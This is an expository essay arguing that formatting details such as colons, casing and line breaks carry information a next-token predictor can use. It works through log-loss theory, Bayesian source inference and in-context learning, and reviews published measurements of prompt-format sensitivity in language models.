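# Why surface formatting is not truly irrelevant to a next-token predictor

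## What a next-token predictor is asked to do, and why formatting became a puzzle

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as programs that predict text. Given the opening of a document, such a program assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Its predictions depend mostly on the words, but also on details that few readers would notice, such as whether a colon or a dash follows a label, whether the label is in capitals, and where a line breaks. Researchers who test language models usually consider this dependence a fault. The opposing argument is that a program trained to predict text should use layout, because layout carries information about the kind of document it is predicting.

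### Tokens

Most language models do not receive text letter by letter. A separate piece of software, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens, which the model reads and writes (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. They name this as one obstacle to counting its letters. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 each time.

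The tokenizer looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary, which may have 200,000 entries, and passes the model a list of entry numbers. A change of case that looks minor on the page can therefore give the model quite different input. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, compared several tokenizers on the same words. LLaMA-3's tokenizer has a single token for "running" but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Gemma-2's keeps "RUNNING" whole, but as a different vocabulary entry from "running". The entry numbers don't show that "running" and "RUNNING" are the same word, so a model has to learn this from the texts in which both occur. Writing entire test questions in capitals increased their token count by about 8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

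A next-token predictor has to predict punctuation and white space, including line breaks, as well as words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) includes both punctuation and white space in the alphabet it uses to define the probability distribution that a language model should learn.

### What the training rewards

A next-token predictor is a model trained to give a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, which is usually called the context. These probabilities, one for each entry in the vocabulary, add up to 1 and form the conditional distribution of the next token, "conditional" because it depends on the context. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text.

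During training the model works through an enormous collection of text, and at each position it incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is log loss, minus the logarithm of that probability. For a text of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the total is

L = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) − …

where the bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, a token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one at 1/1000 costs about ten. Training consists of many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, each of which tends to bring the penalty down.

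A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies in the text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example context "The food was", which "delicious", "expensive" or "bland" might follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word in the training text is "delicious" 50% of the time, "expensive" 30% and "bland" 20%.

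| Prediction (delicious / expensive / bland) | Average log loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 (the true frequencies) | 1.49 |
| 1/3 / 1/3 / 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.82 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | infinite |

Putting a very high probability on the likeliest word can give a worse average log loss than spreading probability evenly, and putting all of it there makes the loss infinite the first time another word appears. The average log loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true conditional distribution, because this loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is and which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. Saunshi and colleagues state this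 result for every context that occurs in the corpus. Penalties with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) trains models with two others, the Brier score and the spherical score.

"True" in this result means true to the training text, so if the corpus repeats a popular error, the best predictor gives that error a high probability. The result covers only contexts that have some chance of occurring in the corpus. Other contexts have no true frequency to match, so the model's output depends on how it generalises from other text. No real model reaches the minimum, which Saunshi and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation, finite data and the limits of what a given network can represent. The theorem therefore describes what training pushes towards, and a particular model may end up some way from it.

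### From predicting text to answering questions

A model that has had only this training is a base model. The problem it was trained on is next-word prediction over Internet text, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that its behaviour makes most sense in that light, even when people use it for something else. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, a task in which the likelihood of the decoded sentence should make no difference. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. (GPT-4 had also had further training as an assistant; McCoy and colleagues left the effect of that training for later work.)

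A base model treats the prompt, the text a user gives it, as the beginning of a document and continues that document. If the prompt is an instruction, the continuation may be a response, but it may just as well be another instruction, as in a list of exercises.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In its first phase, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, the model is still trained to predict next tokens under the same loss, but now on instructions paired with the responses its developers want. Reinforcement learning often follows. People compare responses, a second network is trained to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the model so that its responses score higher with that network. This stage no longer trains the model to forecast text accurately. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after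 reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time, but it was less well calibrated afterwards.

There is another way to get a base model to do a task, which leaves its weights alone. A few-shot prompt shows some solved examples before the question to be answered. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, whose tests typically had room for 10 to 100 examples. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no example in the prompt, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several (the score measures word overlap with the reference answer). *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces a translation prompt of this kind, here without one of its examples:

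```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The arrows separate English from French, and the line breaks separate one example from the next. Anyone who writes a few-shot prompt has to choose separators like these, and one might expect a colon or a tab to work just as well.

### One question in three formats

Surface formatting means a text's separators, casing, spacing, line breaks, list markers and layout, as distinct from its words. Here is one question in three formats. The first follows the "Question: … Answer:" pattern common in tests of language models.

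```
Question: Which planet is nearest the Sun? Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Which planet is nearest the Sun? ANSWER -
```

```
Question:
Which planet is nearest the Sun?
Answer:
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, devised a small grammar for describing such variants. A field consists of a descriptor ("Question"), followed by a separator and then the text. Another mark, usually white space, joins one field to the next. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) calls this mark the connector and varies it independently of the separator. In these terms, the three prompts differ as follows.

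| Format | Casing of descriptors | Separator | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | initial capital | colon | space |
| Capitals | all capitals | hyphen | space |
| Line breaks | initial capital | colon | line break |

The white space around the separator also differs. The colon format has a space after the colon, the capitals format has one on each side of the hyphen, and the line-break format starts a new line after "Question:". The formats use the same words in the same order but produce different tokens, and the difference can extend to the answer. In the standard test prompts that Schaeffer and Koyejo print, the answer begins with a space because it continues the line that ends in "Answer:". An answer on its own line has no such space, and many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

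Both variants differ from the colon format in more than one way, so if a model did better with the capitals format, it would be unclear whether the casing or the hyphen was responsible. Sclar and colleagues therefore also tested what they call atomic changes, which alter only one element, such as the casing of the descriptors.

To measure the effect of a format, researchers give a model the same questions in each format and count the correct answers. They commonly do this in one of two ways. Probability ranking takes the permitted answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Prefix matching lets the model write and checks whether its output begins with the right answer. The methods can disagree because a model may rank the right option above the wrong ones but still be likely to write something that isn't an option. Schaeffer and Koyejo separate these in their analysis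 of log loss on multiple-choice questions, with one term for giving any of the listed answers and another for choosing the correct one among them. Formatting could plausibly affect either term. Sclar and colleagues found larger gaps between formats with prefix matching, as one would expect if some formats lead a model away from the listed answers.

### The puzzle

A person who knows the planets would say "Mercury" to all three prompts and probably not remember which one had the hyphen, but a language model may answer one correctly and not another. In tests by Sclar and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 87.6 percentage points for one model on one task. The models they tested date from 2023 or before, but *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of dependence in later models with post-training by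 changing only the character between the solved examples in a few-shot prompt.

Most researchers who report these effects say they should not happen. Sclar and colleagues list formatting among the features that "should not influence a prompt's interpretation". Su and colleagues write that users and developers hope for models robust to such minor changes. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026), which tests four layouts of the same multiple-choice question, calls small formatting changes "semantically irrelevant to humans". That description leaves open whether the changes are also irrelevant to a program that learned from text alone.

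There are four views of the matter to consider, and they do not all answer the same question.

One reason formatting matters is that it is evidence about the source of a text, meaning the kind of document, site, author or dataset it comes from, and the source affects what comes next. A model that ignored layout would predict less well, so a model trained to minimise log loss should let its predictions vary with layout.

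The opposing view is that format sensitivity, the change in a model's output when only surface formatting changes, is a defect. The question about the planets has one answer, with or without a colon, and the person asking wants that answer. On this view, formatting is a spurious feature because it affects the output when, by the standard of the task, it should not.

Some doubt that "semantically irrelevant" has a definite meaning. A line break that makes no difference in a paragraph of prose can change what a Python program does. If relevance depends on the reader and the kind of text, neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to a class of changes that leave meaning unchanged.

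A few examples and a question may also fit several tasks equally well, in which case two formats could lead a model to different tasks without either being the wrong one. Calling the model's answer under one format an error assumes that the prompt selects a single task, and with it a task conditional, which is the distribution of correct answers given an input and that task.

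## The case that formatting is evidence a predictor should use

The argument for using formatting begins with the variety of the text that a next-token predictor learns from. It has five premises.

1. Training text is a mixture of sources, such as manuals, exam papers, forum threads and program code.
2. Sources differ in formatting. A colon after "Question", for example, is commoner in some kinds of document than in others.
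3. The words so far often leave the source uncertain.
4. Some of the sources that formatting helps to tell apart differ in what comes next, even after the same words.
5. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, given everything in the context.

If all five hold, the predictor with the lowest log loss will sometimes give different probabilities after the same words in different formats. (The differences between sources could in principle cancel exactly, but there is no reason to expect that.)

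The fifth premise is the theorem about log loss, and the others are claims about text that researchers can check by counting. Those claims also limit the argument's scope. When a prompt begins with a line of Python, the words leave little doubt about the source, so the format can't add much. A quiz question about the planets could come from an exam paper, a textbook, a trivia site or a forum, so the format can add more. Even then, the format helps predict the answer only if it separates sources whose answers differ. If two exam boards use different layouts but print equally reliable answers, identifying the board from its layout would change the posterior over sources but not the predicted probability of a correct answer.

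### What formatting is worth

Let C be the words so far, F their formatting and Y the continuation, and let p denote frequencies in the training text. A predictor that is given only the words minimizes its average log loss by assigning Y the probability p(Y | C), and that minimum loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | C). If it is also given the formatting, the best probability is p(Y | C, F) and the minimum loss is H(Y | C, F).

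To compare them, take a single context with words c and formatting f. A predictor that ignores the formatting there pays, on average,

Σ_y p(y | c, f) × [log p(y | c, f) − log p(y | c)]

more than one that uses it. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, so it is never negative. Its average over all contexts is the conditional mutual information between Y and F given C:

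H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C) ≥ 0

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. Formatting is therefore worthless to an ideal predictor only if p(Y | c, f) equals p(Y | c) in every context that occurs, that is, if Y is independent of F given C. Otherwise, a predictor that ignores formatting has a higher loss than it needs to.

*On Experiments* (2025) derives the same identity in a few lines for a predictor that starts with no context. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) covers the case needed here, in which the predictor already has some information (the words) and receives more (the formatting). It also shows that mutual information is more than a by-product of choosing log loss. It starts with an arbitrary loss function and requires only that re-describing the outcome, without losing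 anything that the side information bears on, does not make the side information look more useful. When there are three or more possible outcomes, as there are with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

*On Experiments* also recovers the data processing inequality from the same theory. Processing an observation can't add information about the thing observed. Suppose a developer ran all text through software that changed every separator to a colon and every label to lower case. An ideal predictor would do no better on the cleaned text than on the original, and would do worse if the discarded formatting carried any information about the words that follow.

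The proof doesn't show which part of Y the formatting helps to predict. Some of the benefit is surely trivial. After "Question:", the next label is more likely to be "Answer:" than "ANSWER -", and a predictor needs the earlier formatting to predict this. Someone who only cares whether the answer is right can define Y as the answer with its formatting removed. The same inequality then holds, but the mutual information may be much smaller, and for some questions it could be zero.

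### Predicting by weighing sources

The derivation doesn't mention sources at all. They come in as an explanation of why formatting and continuation should be related. With s for a source, the rules of probability allow one to write the best prediction as a sum:

p(Y | C, F) = Σ_s p(s | C, F) × p(Y | s, C, F)

Each source contributes its own prediction, weighted by the posterior over sources. Bayes' rule gives the weights, up to a constant that makes them add up to 1:

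p(s | C, F) ∝ p(s) × p(C | s) × p(F | s, C)

These factors are the share of training text that comes from the source, the probability of the words given the source, and the probability of the formatting given the source and the words. The simplest version of the argument assumes that once the source and the words are fixed, formatting makes no further difference to Y, so it matters only through the weights on the sources. This assumption is reasonable for a quiz but false for Python, where indentation is part of the program.

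Most training documents carry no label naming their source, so a network would have to learn to infer sources from the text alone. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single writer, without identifying the writers. A simple classifier could then identify the type of writer from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. The internal state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first type of writer, 89% of its output fitted that type.

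The articles in this experiment were bare lists of propositions, so the only clue to the author was what the author believed. The experiment supports the claim that training on prediction can teach a network to infer an unlabelled source. The argument also depends on language models doing this with formatting, which would have to be tested separately.

### Answer keys and forum posts

A small example shows how much formatting could affect an ideal predictor. Suppose quiz questions occur in only two kinds of document, answer keys and forum posts, with these invented numbers.

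| | Answer keys | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the answer is correct | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of Format 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chance of Format 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The words of the question are equally likely in both. When the question comes in Format 1, the weight for answer keys is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 and the weight for forum posts is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The posterior probability of an answer key is 0.060 / 0.076, or 0.79. The probability that a correct answer follows is then

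0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82

Format 2 is equally common in both kinds of document, so the probability that the document is an answer key stays at 0.2, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The formats have nothing to do with astronomy, but the ideal predictor is 24 percentage points more likely to continue with the right planet after Format 1.

A gap in probability need not produce a gap in measured accuracy. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will be right in both formats here, because even 0.58 is more than half. The format changes the chosen answer only if one particular mistake is common in the less reliable source. Suppose there are two possible answers and forum posts give the wrong one 70% of the time. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.77 after Format 1 and 0.42 after Format 2, so the ideal predictor would answer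 correctly after Format 1 and repeat the common mistake after Format 2.

In the original example, using format lowers log loss by an average of only about 0.015 bits per question, which is the mutual information between format and correctness if every other format counts as a single third category. The saving averages 0.18 bits within Format 1 documents, but only 7.6% of documents use that format. A rare format can therefore have a large effect on the best prediction, even though ignoring it would increase a model's average log loss very little.

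#### Adding solved examples

Now suppose that five solved examples come before the question, and that the content of each one, leaving format aside, is three times as likely in an answer key as in a forum post. (A correct answer on its own gives a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and terse wording might account for the rest.) The odds, meaning the probability of an answer key divided by that of a forum post, start at 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Format 1 multiplies them by 15, Format 2 by 1 and each solved example by 3.

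| Solved examples | Correct answer, Format 1 | Correct answer, Format 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816 | 0.580 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.671 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.848 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.006 |

Five examples multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. An answer key is then almost certain in either format, so the format adds little information. By this argument, a predictor should be most sensitive to format when the prompt contains little other evidence about its source. Only measurements can show whether real models follow this pattern.

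The gap can grow before it shrinks as examples are added. Suppose that answer keys make up 1% of documents instead of 20%. With no examples, the gap is only 0.05, because a forum post remains the better guess even after Format 1. Three examples bring the two sources closer to even odds, and the gap rises to 0.24 before falling to 0.11 at five. A cue worth 15 to 1 has its greatest effect when the odds from the other evidence are about 1 to 4. The original example starts close to those odds, so it shows the cue near its strongest.

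#### Why repetition adds little

Solved examples usually repeat the prompt's format, but the evidence from format doesn't grow along with the evidence from content, because a writer tends to choose a format once and keep it for the whole document. After one question in Format 1, the next is very likely to be in Format 1 whatever the source, so it does little to distinguish the sources. If each of six questions in Format 1 were independent evidence of 15 to 1, together they would provide evidence of 15⁶, or more than eleven million to one, but the actual evidence is far weaker.

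Suppose answer keys keep their format from one question to the next 99% of the time, and forum posts 95%. Each repetition multiplies the odds in favor of an answer key by 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04, and five repetitions multiply them by 1.23. This raises the evidence from format from 15:1 to about 18:1. A change of format between two questions would be stronger evidence than a repetition, since a change is five times as likely in a forum post as in an answer key.

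Content doesn't repeat in this way, at least if the examples are varied. Five correct answers are then five separate signs of a careful source. If all five questions came from the same list of planets, the evidence would overlap, and a factor of 3 for each answer would be too high.

### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

The best-known theoretical account of such prompts concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt containing the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from such lists and they are unusual as text.

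In Xie and colleagues' model of training text, every document has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Formally, the concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict the next token well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

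p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the weighted sum over sources again, with concepts in place of sources and an integral to allow for infinitely many concepts. Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of examples grows, the model's top answer becomes the best answer for the task, if each example carries enough evidence about the concept. They assume that the model fits its training text exactly and that the concept behind the prompt appears in that text.

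They also make assumptions about delimiters, the marks that separate one example from the next, such as a line break. Certain hidden states always produce the delimiter and no other state ever does. They further assume that no delimiter is much likelier under one concept than under another. An "adversarial" delimiter, in their terms, could look like part of an example. The condition for their theorem is that, for every wrong concept θ, the evidence in one example against θ and in favour of the right concept θ* exceeds two error terms:

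Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, where ε_delim = 2(log c₂ − log c₁) + log c₄ − log c₃

The left side adds up how far the two concepts' predictions differ over the tokens of an example. On the right, ε_start allows for the unnatural way each example begins. The constant c₂ is an upper limit on the chance of moving to a delimiter under a wrong concept, and c₁ is a lower limit on that chance under the right one. The other two constants bound the chance of starting in a delimiter state. If c₂ were 0.2 and c₁ were 0.01, the part of ε_delim that depends on them would be 8.6 bits, and the content of each example would have to outweigh at least that much.

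So the theorem supports the case for formatting less directly than its subject might suggest. It treats delimiters only as a source of error, and it assumes they are about equally likely under every concept. That assumption excludes a cue like Format 1, which is 15 times as common in one source as in the other. Xie and colleagues prove that enough evidence from content can overcome a limited amount of misleading formatting. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a delimiter that violates it may still do no harm.

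Their analysis also differs from the quiz example in a way that matters for long prompts. It allows for an error from the delimiter at every example, so adding examples doesn't dilute the error, and content prevails only if it provides more evidence per example than the delimiter can take away. If writers instead choose a format once per document, even weak evidence from content will eventually outweigh the format, as long as it keeps favoring the same source.

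A later Stanford AI Lab blog post that builds on this theory gives formatting a more useful role, counting it among the things from which a model can infer the concept, along with the inputs, the outputs and the pairing between them. Its example is a page of frequently asked questions, which alternates between questions and answers, so a predictor that recognises the pattern early will do better on the rest. The post uses the same idea to explain why few-shot prompts keep most of their benefit when researchers replace the example answers with random ones. This removes the evidence in the pairing but leaves the evidence in the format and the rest of the prompt.

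Xie and colleagues also tested the theory on GINC, an artificial corpus with 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens and five concepts. Networks trained on it became more accurate when the prompt contained more and longer examples. Extra examples no longer helped when the researchers built the corpus from a single concept or made its transitions random. The networks also failed on concepts absent from training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) draws a distinction that fits this result, between recognising a skill from training and learning a new one from the prompt. Xie and colleagues' theory explains recognition, and the case for formatting is limited in the same way, because a format can only point to a kind of text that the model was trained on.

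### "Simulators"

Outside academic papers, the usual reference for this view of language models is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus published in September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site. janus describes the objective of predictive training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". This means that training rewards a model for working out what usually follows text like its input. janus calls such a model a simulator because repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the text produces a continuation that follows the same statistical rules as the training data.

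The essay mostly covers broader questions, such as whether a model has goals of its own or only continues text about characters who have them, but its discussion of question answering is relevant to formatting. According to janus, training makes a base model realistic rather than correct. A few-shot prompt gets correct answers by setting up a document, a list of correctly answered questions, whose realistic continuation is another correct answer. janus adds that a given prompt of this kind isn't guaranteed to bring out the best the model can do. By extension, if the answer depends on what kind of list the prompt appears to be, anything typical of reliable lists should improve it, including layout details such as colons.

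The case for formatting requires only that a model's probabilities vary with the evidence about a text's source. A model could produce such probabilities in many ways, so the case doesn't depend on the model containing a working replica of the author, even though the word "simulator" can suggest one.

janus raises several doubts about the picture. The text in a prompt usually leaves out much of what determined the continuation in the original document. Different rules could fit the training data equally well and diverge on text unlike it. And a trained network may not have learned the objective that its training rewards. The last two are awkward for the argument about formatting, because prompts in unusual formats are just the sort of text on which two models with equally good training loss might disagree.

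A realistic predictor can also make mistakes by giving common associations too much weight. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Xie and colleagues' sum to errors of this kind. It treats a prompt as containing "keys", which may be words or structural patterns, and each key is evidence about the task. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues argue that short distances and walking occur together so often in training text that this association outweighs the purpose of the trip. Their theorem partly assumes this result, because it stipulates that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two competing keys. An ideal predictor would use the rest of the prompt. Still, the same formula can describe a mistake when the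 weights are wrong, and a formatting cue with too much weight would cause mistakes in the same way.

### When a real model may do better by ignoring formatting

The inequality I(Y; F | C) ≥ 0 compares two ideal predictors that know the true frequencies and can compute anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to limited predictors by restricting them to a fixed family V, such as all those that a certain network can represent. The usable information in a piece of evidence is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach without the evidence, minus the lowest that any member can reach with it.

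Their leading example is an encrypted message. By the ordinary definition, it carries as much information as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it is nearly useless to a reader who can't, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader. The data processing inequality therefore fails for limited predictors. Software that standardised every separator might help a real predictor, though never an ideal one, because it would remove variation that the model would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

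Usable information is still never negative if the family V allows what Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, meaning that for any prediction a member can make, some member makes that prediction regardless of the evidence. Many machine-learning models meet this condition, often because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore an input. *Conditional probing* (2021) adapts the definition to measure how much new evidence adds to a baseline the predictor already has, which is the situation here. However, these guarantees apply only to the best member of the family. The member that training produces may use formatting so badly that it predicts worse than a simpler model that ignores it.

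A model that uses formatting may predict worse than one that ignores it because it has seen too few examples of a format. In the quiz example, Format 2 has no bearing on the answer, and the true chance of a correct answer is 0.58. If only ten training documents used Format 2, eight or more of them would have a correct answer by luck about 14% of the time. A model that saw eight and learned a probability of 0.8 would lose an average of 0.18 bits per question compared with a model that ignored the format, which is as much as the ideal predictor gains from Format 1. Xu and colleagues prove a general bound on errors of this type. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and is looser for more flexible families of predictors. A model has plenty of data on common formats but may have almost none on the odd combinations of casing and spacing that researchers try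 in tests, and there a cautious model would rely on the words.

Even an ideal predictor does worse on some individual questions when it uses formatting. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative for a single case, although the average is not. In the quiz example, using Format 1 lowers the loss by 0.49 bits when the answer that follows is correct and raises it by 1.19 bits when it is wrong. The reductions are much more frequent, so using the format lowers the average loss. A single right or wrong answer under one format therefore doesn't show whether the model drew a good inference.

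The GINC experiments show how far a trained network can be from the ideal, even on text built to fit the theory. Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in every possible order and found that the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. Their proof approximates the evidence in a prompt as a product with one factor per example. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so we wouldn't expect inference about the concept to produce variation that large. A good score on the training objective didn't ensure good use of the prompt either. On the version of GINC with 50 vocabulary items, a 12-layer transformer had a slightly better log loss on held-out text (1.33) than an LSTM, an older type of network (1.35). But given 64 examples, the transformer answered 81% of questions correctly and the LSTM 96%.

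## The case that format sensitivity is a defect

The view that format sensitivity is a defect starts from what users expect. People who ask a language model a question don't usually mean anything by their punctuation, and if a colleague types the same question with a dash instead of a colon, they expect the colleague to get the same answer. Supporters of this view judge a model by the task its user had in mind. By that standard, a colon shouldn't change a model's answer about which planet is nearest the Sun, even if it helps the model distinguish answer keys from forum posts.

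Format sensitivity can also make benchmark scores a poor measure of what a model knows. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues point out in *When Punctuation Matters* (2025) that many large benchmarks put every question in a single format, which makes sense only if the format doesn't affect the score. Sclar and colleagues add that papers rarely report their formats. If formats do matter, a gain that researchers credit to better training data or a larger network could come from a change of punctuation. Sclar and colleagues cite a June 2023 post in which Armen Aghajanyan reported that an internal model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose by 6 to 10 points when the options had the form (A) instead of A.

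### A grammar that decides which formats are equivalent

To test models against this standard, Sclar and colleagues first had to decide which prompts were equivalent. Their grammar lets descriptors, separators and connectors vary. In lists of options, the numbering (A and B, 1 and 2, or Roman numerals) and the marks around each item can also vary.

Two formats are equivalent if they follow the same rules and use the same descriptors, even if their casing, separators, connectors and list markers differ. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Answer: …", which uses a different descriptor. Sclar and colleagues wrote the grammar by hand to keep these equivalences strict. They checked that it could produce the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Extra rules exclude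 some unnatural layouts, such as putting a line break after every label but not between fields.

This procedure doesn't measure whether two formats mean the same thing. Sclar and colleagues write that their definition of equivalence is strict enough to assume it. Few people would dispute this for the casing of a label, but list markers are less clear. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the correct response changes from "B" to "II", so two "equivalent" formats can require different outputs. Sclar and colleagues also acknowledge that people are more likely to write some of these formats than others. A double colon after a label is rare, and so is `<sep>`, one of the permitted connectors.

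### Results on 53 tasks

They chose 53 tasks from the collection, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 other kinds of classification. For each task they kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so only the format varied. The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), Falcon-7B, its instruction-tuned version Falcon-7B-Instruct, and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a gap of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Several had gaps of more than 70 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, with five solved examples instead of one, and with instruction tuning.

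Ten formats are a small sample, and a spread can only grow when one adds more. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten to twenty would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Because testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, they built a search tool, FormatSpread. It tries formats on small batches of questions and spends most of its budget on those that look best, then on those that look worst. Among 320 formats per task it found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The maximum of 87.6 points belongs to LLaMA-2-70B in this wider search, and the maximum for GPT-3.5 was 56.2. (These two models had different scoring methods, so the figures don't show which is more sensitive.)

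A search for extremes shows how bad an unlucky choice of format can be, but a typical choice has a smaller effect. When Sclar and colleagues tried 500 formats on each of 30 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, the median standard deviation was only about 4 points, so a format picked at random will usually score within several points of the average.

Even modest differences between formats can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the loser won by at least two points in another format 14.1% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so a researcher using either format alone would have had good statistical grounds for the wrong general conclusion. Reversals between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B were about as common, and 47% were significant in both directions.

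### Changing one thing at a time

The most extreme single change that Sclar and colleagues print comes from a task in which the model reads a passage and says whether it concerns gender, profession, race or religion, the four types of stereotype in the data. With braces where the text goes, the two formats are

```
passage:{}
 answer:{}
```

```
passage {}
 answer {}
```

The model chose the right category for 4.3% of passages with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four categories would give 25%. A model can score far below that if it gives almost every passage the same label and that label is seldom right. If this happened here, the colons led the model to stop distinguishing between passages at all, rather than making it slightly worse at recognising stereotypes.

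The table lists this result with four others, all scored by probability ranking. Sclar and colleagues selected these examples for their size, so the examples are not typical.

| Task number | Single change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | colon after each label becomes a space | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| 317 | add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| 904 | remove the space after each double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
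| 322 | labels from all capitals to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| 279 | labels from initial capitals to all capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The same formatting change can help on one task and hurt on another. Adding a space after a double colon helped on task 317 but hurt on task 904, and capitals helped on task 279 but hurt on task 322. On task 280, the result also depended on the scoring method. With prefix matching, the format with colons did better, scoring 61.2% against 33.2%, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. For the Falcon models under prefix matching, a format's accuracy had a correlation above 0.93 with the share of its answers that were permitted, whether right or wrong, so formats that scored badly usually produced few permitted answers.

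Most single changes have much smaller effects. About 11% of single changes moved accuracy by five points or more with probability ranking, and 24% did with prefix matching. There is also little sign of general rules that a user could learn. Across 31 tasks, Sclar and colleagues looked for pairs of formatting choices for which the middle halves of the accuracy ranges didn't overlap. They found such a pair of separators on 43% of tasks, but such a pair of casings on only 3%. Casing can change a result considerably, but it is almost no use on its own for predicting how well a format will do.

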